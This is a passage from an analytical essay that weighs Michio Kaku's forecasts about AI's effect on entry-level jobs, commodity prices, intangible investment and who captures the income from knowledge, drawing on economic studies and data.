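Kaku predicted that entry-level jobs would suffer, but he blamed offshoring and poor schooling, neither of which fits the recent decline well. If employers were mainly sending junior work abroad, the losses should be concentrated in jobs that people can do remotely. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for whether a job can be done remotely, the gap only narrowed from 17.9 to 17.3 percentage points. Offshoring and AI are both easier, though, when an employer can write down exactly what the work involves.

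Poor schooling is an even weaker explanation. It should hurt people who left school with few skills, but exposed occupations employ many graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If they are right, Kaku's remedy of better education would help only if it gave students more practice and judgement, because more of the usual teaching would train them to do what the software already does.

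### Will adaptation be gradual?

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everybody out of work. He compares AI with electricity. An invention first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan expects AI to transform work on the scale of the industrial revolution, and advises people to build skills that complement it, including taste and judgement.

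The Danish results fit this account well. By late 2024, most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and some workers had new tasks such as checking AI output, but pay and hours had not changed. Narayanan makes an exception for a break in the trend, such as AI that builds its own successors. Such a break has become less remote. According to Europa Press, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that it could soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Narayanan would answer that organisations would still change slowly, even with faster progress in the laboratory.

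But employers can hire fewer people without reorganising. A law firm can take ten years to change how it works and still halve its intake of trainees next autumn, and a client who needs one illustration has nothing to reorganise. People trying to enter a profession can therefore face abrupt change even when the economy as a whole changes gradually. They will also find Narayanan's advice hardest to follow, because most professionals learn judgement in junior jobs.

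## Is wealth shifting to "intellectual capitalism"?

Businesses in rich countries invest far more in software, research and brands than they did a generation ago, which fits Kaku's forecast. The reasons he gave for the shift have proved less accurate. Commodity prices have not fallen steadily, and AI is lowering the price of some kinds of thinking, although he expected thinking to stay scarce. The income from knowledge also doesn't necessarily go to the people who have that knowledge.

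### Where the argument came from

Kaku reasoned that commodities get cheaper every year while brainpower stays scarce, so wealth comes to depend on knowledge and judgement. He told Democracy Now! that countries relying on commodities alone would be "doomed to poverty". He thought China understood this, because it was using the proceeds of cheap labour to move into science and sending its best students to American universities.

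The idea is older than Kaku's 2011 book, which quotes Lester Thurow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the British journalist Hamish McRae. McRae argued in *The World in 2020* (1994) that land, capital and natural resources now mattered less to a country's growth than the quality and organisation of its people. Kaku made the same case in his own *Visions* (1997). A Rollins College course page, *Visions of a limitless future from science and bio mechanical invention*, reproduces a passage that includes Thurow's line that "knowledge and skills now stand alone as the only sources of comparative advantage". A country has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than other countries would.

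The management writer Peter Drucker went further in *Post-Capitalist Society* (1993). He thought knowledge was already replacing land, labour and capital as the basis of wealth, and expected the change to be complete between 2010 and 2020. Kaku therefore made much the same forecast almost twenty years later, but with a later completion date.

### Have commodities become cheaper?

As evidence, Kaku pointed to the fall in natural resource prices between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. These dates favour his argument. *From Boom to Bust*, by the economic historian David Jacks (2013), tracked the prices of 40 commodities, adjusted for American inflation, and separated the slow trend from swings that last 20 to 70 years. One of these swings peaked in the 1970s and ended in 1996, so Kaku measured from near the top to the bottom. Prices then climbed until 2010, the year before his book came out.

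In *From boom to bust*, his update to 2023, Jacks (2024) estimated that the trend in commodity prices had risen modestly over longer periods, by 41 per cent since 1900, 47 per cent since 1950 and 16 per cent since 1975. Within that average, crops have become cheaper, while energy and precious metals have become more expensive. Kaku was right about food over the long run, but he generalised from it to all commodities. Yet he told Democracy Now! in the same interview that fossil fuels were going up in price every year on average.

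Other economists have found a long decline in commodity prices. *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2016) reports a downward trend since the seventeenth century, with several breaks. Much of the disagreement comes from what goes into the index. Jacks notes that one well-known study, which found prices falling by about 1 per cent a year, covered metals and crops but no energy. His own index weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, soon after the first oil shock, so oil has a large weight.

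Prices since Kaku wrote support him better. The table uses the annual indexes in the World Bank's *CMO April 2026 Forecasts* (2026). The last column adjusts them for American consumer prices, which rose by almost half between 2010 and 2025.

| Commodity group | 2025 price (2010 = 100) | 2025 price after inflation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90 | 61 |
| Food | 109 | 74 |
| Metals and minerals | 112 | 76 |
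| Fertilisers | 139 | 94 |
| All of the above and other commodities, except precious metals | 98 | 67 |
| Precious metals | 259 | 175 |

A fall of a third in fifteen years is weak evidence for the forecast because 2010 was a peak, and Kaku's original evidence had the same weakness. Part of the fall has also reversed. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecasts a 7 per cent decline in 2027 after this year's rise. War in the Middle East caused much of that rise by cutting oil supplies, so the rise is a poor guide to the long-run trend. The increase in metal prices is a bigger problem for Kaku's forecast, because an economy based on knowledge still needs a great deal of copper. Aluminium, copper and tin all reached record prices in 2026, partly because of demand from the data centres that run AI.

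The data do support a weaker version of Kaku's claim. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the prices of 42 natural resources between 1960 and 2016. After inflation, 23 had risen and 19 had fallen, but only crude oil, gold and silver had risen faster than average income per person. A country that sells the same amount of copper or wheat per person every year will therefore usually fall behind, even if the real price doesn't fall. To keep up, it has to produce more per worker or sell something else.

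"Doomed to poverty" is still too strong. Norway and Australia have become rich with large commodity exports, though both also have well-educated workforces, and Qatar has become one of the richest countries per head mainly by selling gas. Qatar's bigger problem is its dependence on a few installations and one shipping route. The World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026) assumes that the Qatari gas-export plants damaged in the conflict will stay offline through its forecast for early 2027. Such sudden losses and price swings are a better reason to diversify than a steady decline in prices.

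### Investment in knowledge

The growth of knowledge-based wealth is the best-supported part of the forecast. Economists call spending on software, data, research, design, brands and organisational know-how intangible investment, and spending on buildings and machines tangible investment. According to WIPO (2025), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, intangible investment grew by 143 per cent between 1995 and 2024, while tangible investment grew by 32 per cent.

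The gap has kept widening since Kaku wrote. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) reports that intangible investment has grown more than three times as fast as tangible investment since 2008. It passed $10 trillion in 2025, almost half of it in the United States, and came to nearly 13 per cent of GDP in the economies covered. WIPO (2026) announced in July that intangible investment grew by 5.5 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, against 3.2 per cent for tangible investment.

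These figures leave out China, the world's second-largest economy and largest manufacturer. The 29 economies in the study produce 57 per cent of the world's GDP, according to The Jordan Times' *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level*. The world as a whole may therefore be shifting less than the study suggests.

Investment figures also measure what companies spend, not what they earn from it. A soft-drink maker's advertising counts as intangible investment, but if it only takes customers from a rival, the country is no richer. And intangible assets are not the same as human brainpower, since a company can keep selling software after the programmers who wrote it leave. The figures show that knowledge has become a larger part of what businesses own, as Kaku predicted, but not whether the people who supply it have stayed scarce and well paid, as he also expected.

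### What if machines can think cheaply?

Once software can do a mental task well enough, competition pushes down the price of that task, as it does for food and factory goods. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

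As an illustration with invented prices, suppose AI can do a task as well as a person for $26, and that its cost falls 13-fold a year. A customer who does not mind who does the work will pay a person no more than the AI costs:

| | Cost of the AI, and the most a person can charge |
|---|---|
| Now | $26 |
| After one year | $2 |
| After two years | About 15 cents |

A person who takes an hour to do the task could not live on $2 an hour, let alone 15 cents. Being highly educated would not help, because the price of the substitute limits what the person can earn, however hard the skill was to learn.

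Real work rarely meets these conditions in full. If checking each AI result takes $10 worth of someone's time, a person whose work needs no checking can still charge a little over $10 after two years, because by then almost the whole cost of using AI is the checking. Epoch's estimate also applies to a fixed level of performance. Employers who want the newest and best model pay much more, and a hard project may need many attempts. The cap will therefore apply first to short, standard tasks whose results are easy to check, such as translating a product description.

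As AI makes some tasks cheaper, the tasks it cannot do may become more valuable. If a building design has ten steps and AI makes nine of them nearly free, developers will commission more designs, and each will still need someone to do the tenth step. An architect who is good at that step could earn more than before, but if thousands of other people can do it too, competition will keep fees down and most of the saving will go to the developer.

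The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is a mathematical model of an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. People with the right skills can earn a premium while some bottlenecks still need them, but the economy automates every bottleneck as computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work, but their pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not grow with it.

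People's pay need not fall to zero even if its share of income does. The model also assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything of economic value, which Kaku denied. It supports his forecast for as long as machines cannot do some important tasks, which could be a few years or several decades. It does not support his belief that brainpower will remain scarce because nobody can manufacture a brain.

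### Cheap chips and valuable software

Kaku expected computer chips to become so cheap that manufacturers would put them in everything, while software, which he thought only people could write, would hold its value. The success of the chip company Nvidia, the most profitable business of the AI boom, appears at first to contradict this. Its revenue in one quarter was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. About 93 per cent of that revenue came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or about 56 per cent of revenue.

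Kaku's defenders can reply that Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software that programmers use to run them, but pays other companies, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture them. On this view, its profits are a return on ideas, and the company is a prime example of intellectual capitalism.

This is a good reply for Nvidia, but it does not support the contrast between hardware and software, because TSMC is also very profitable and its business is mass production. Kaku treated manufacturing as the part anyone could copy, but for the most advanced chips it is one of the hardest parts. Few companies can make them, and a competitor would need years of experience and factories costing tens of billions of dollars.

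Kaku was right that a given amount of computing would keep getting cheaper, but customers bought so much more of it that total spending on chips rose. AI now does much of the work of writing code, which he thought would keep software scarce. A software company may still have something valuable, such as its customers' data or trust, but the labour of writing the program protects it less than it did in 2011.

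### Who gets the money?

Horace Campbell, a political scientist at Syracuse University, reviewed the book for Pambazuka News in *Science, the future, and the revolutionary moment* and called its chapter on wealth the weakest. He objected that Kaku described a new stage of capitalism without discussing exploitation or corporate power. He pointed out that public money had paid for much of the research Kaku admired, while drug companies used the cost of research to justify high prices. He thought intellectual capitalism would leave ownership unchanged and so produce the same winners and losers.

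Kaku thought the problem was training for jobs, not access to computers. His point about access has held up fairly well, since a cheap phone is enough to use a chatbot. But it does not address Campbell's argument, because using a chatbot does not give the user a share in the company that sells it.

Kaku and Campbell also mean different things by "capitalist". RSNA's *Daily Bulletin 2017* (2017) reports that Kaku told radiologists the winners would be "the intellectual capitalists", because they know the weaknesses of robots. He means skilled workers whose capital is their knowledge, while Campbell is concerned with those who own the patents, software and laboratories.

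The fall in labour's share of income, the part workers receive as pay and benefits, suggests that this distinction matters. In the third quarter of 2025 the share in American non-farm business was 53.8 per cent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. Worldwide, the share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, according to the International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook: September 2024 Update*. If knowledge had become the main source of wealth and workers had kept the income from it, their share should have held steady or risen.

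AI cannot have caused most of this, because the American decline began long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, among other things. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, offers an explanation that bears directly on Kaku's forecast. It attributes the whole American decline to the way statisticians now count software, research and artistic works. Statisticians used to treat this spending as a running cost. They now treat it as investment, which adds to measured national income, and they assign the added income to the owners of capital. Part of the fall may therefore be due to accounting, though the accounting has a real basis, since the owner of a program or patent usually does collect the income from it.

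Labour's share is a crude measure of inequality, because it counts a chief executive's salary as labour income along with a cleaner's. It also leaves out workers' income from investments. Drucker had expected pension funds and insurers to make ordinary citizens the owners of big business, which would have partly answered Campbell's objection. That has happened only in part. Many American workers have retirement savings in shares, but the richest tenth of households hold well over four-fifths of the shares and mutual funds that households own, according to the Federal Reserve. Kaku's education policy could raise what people earn from their skills, but it would do little for workers if AI can supply the same skills for a few cents and they own no part of the company selling it.
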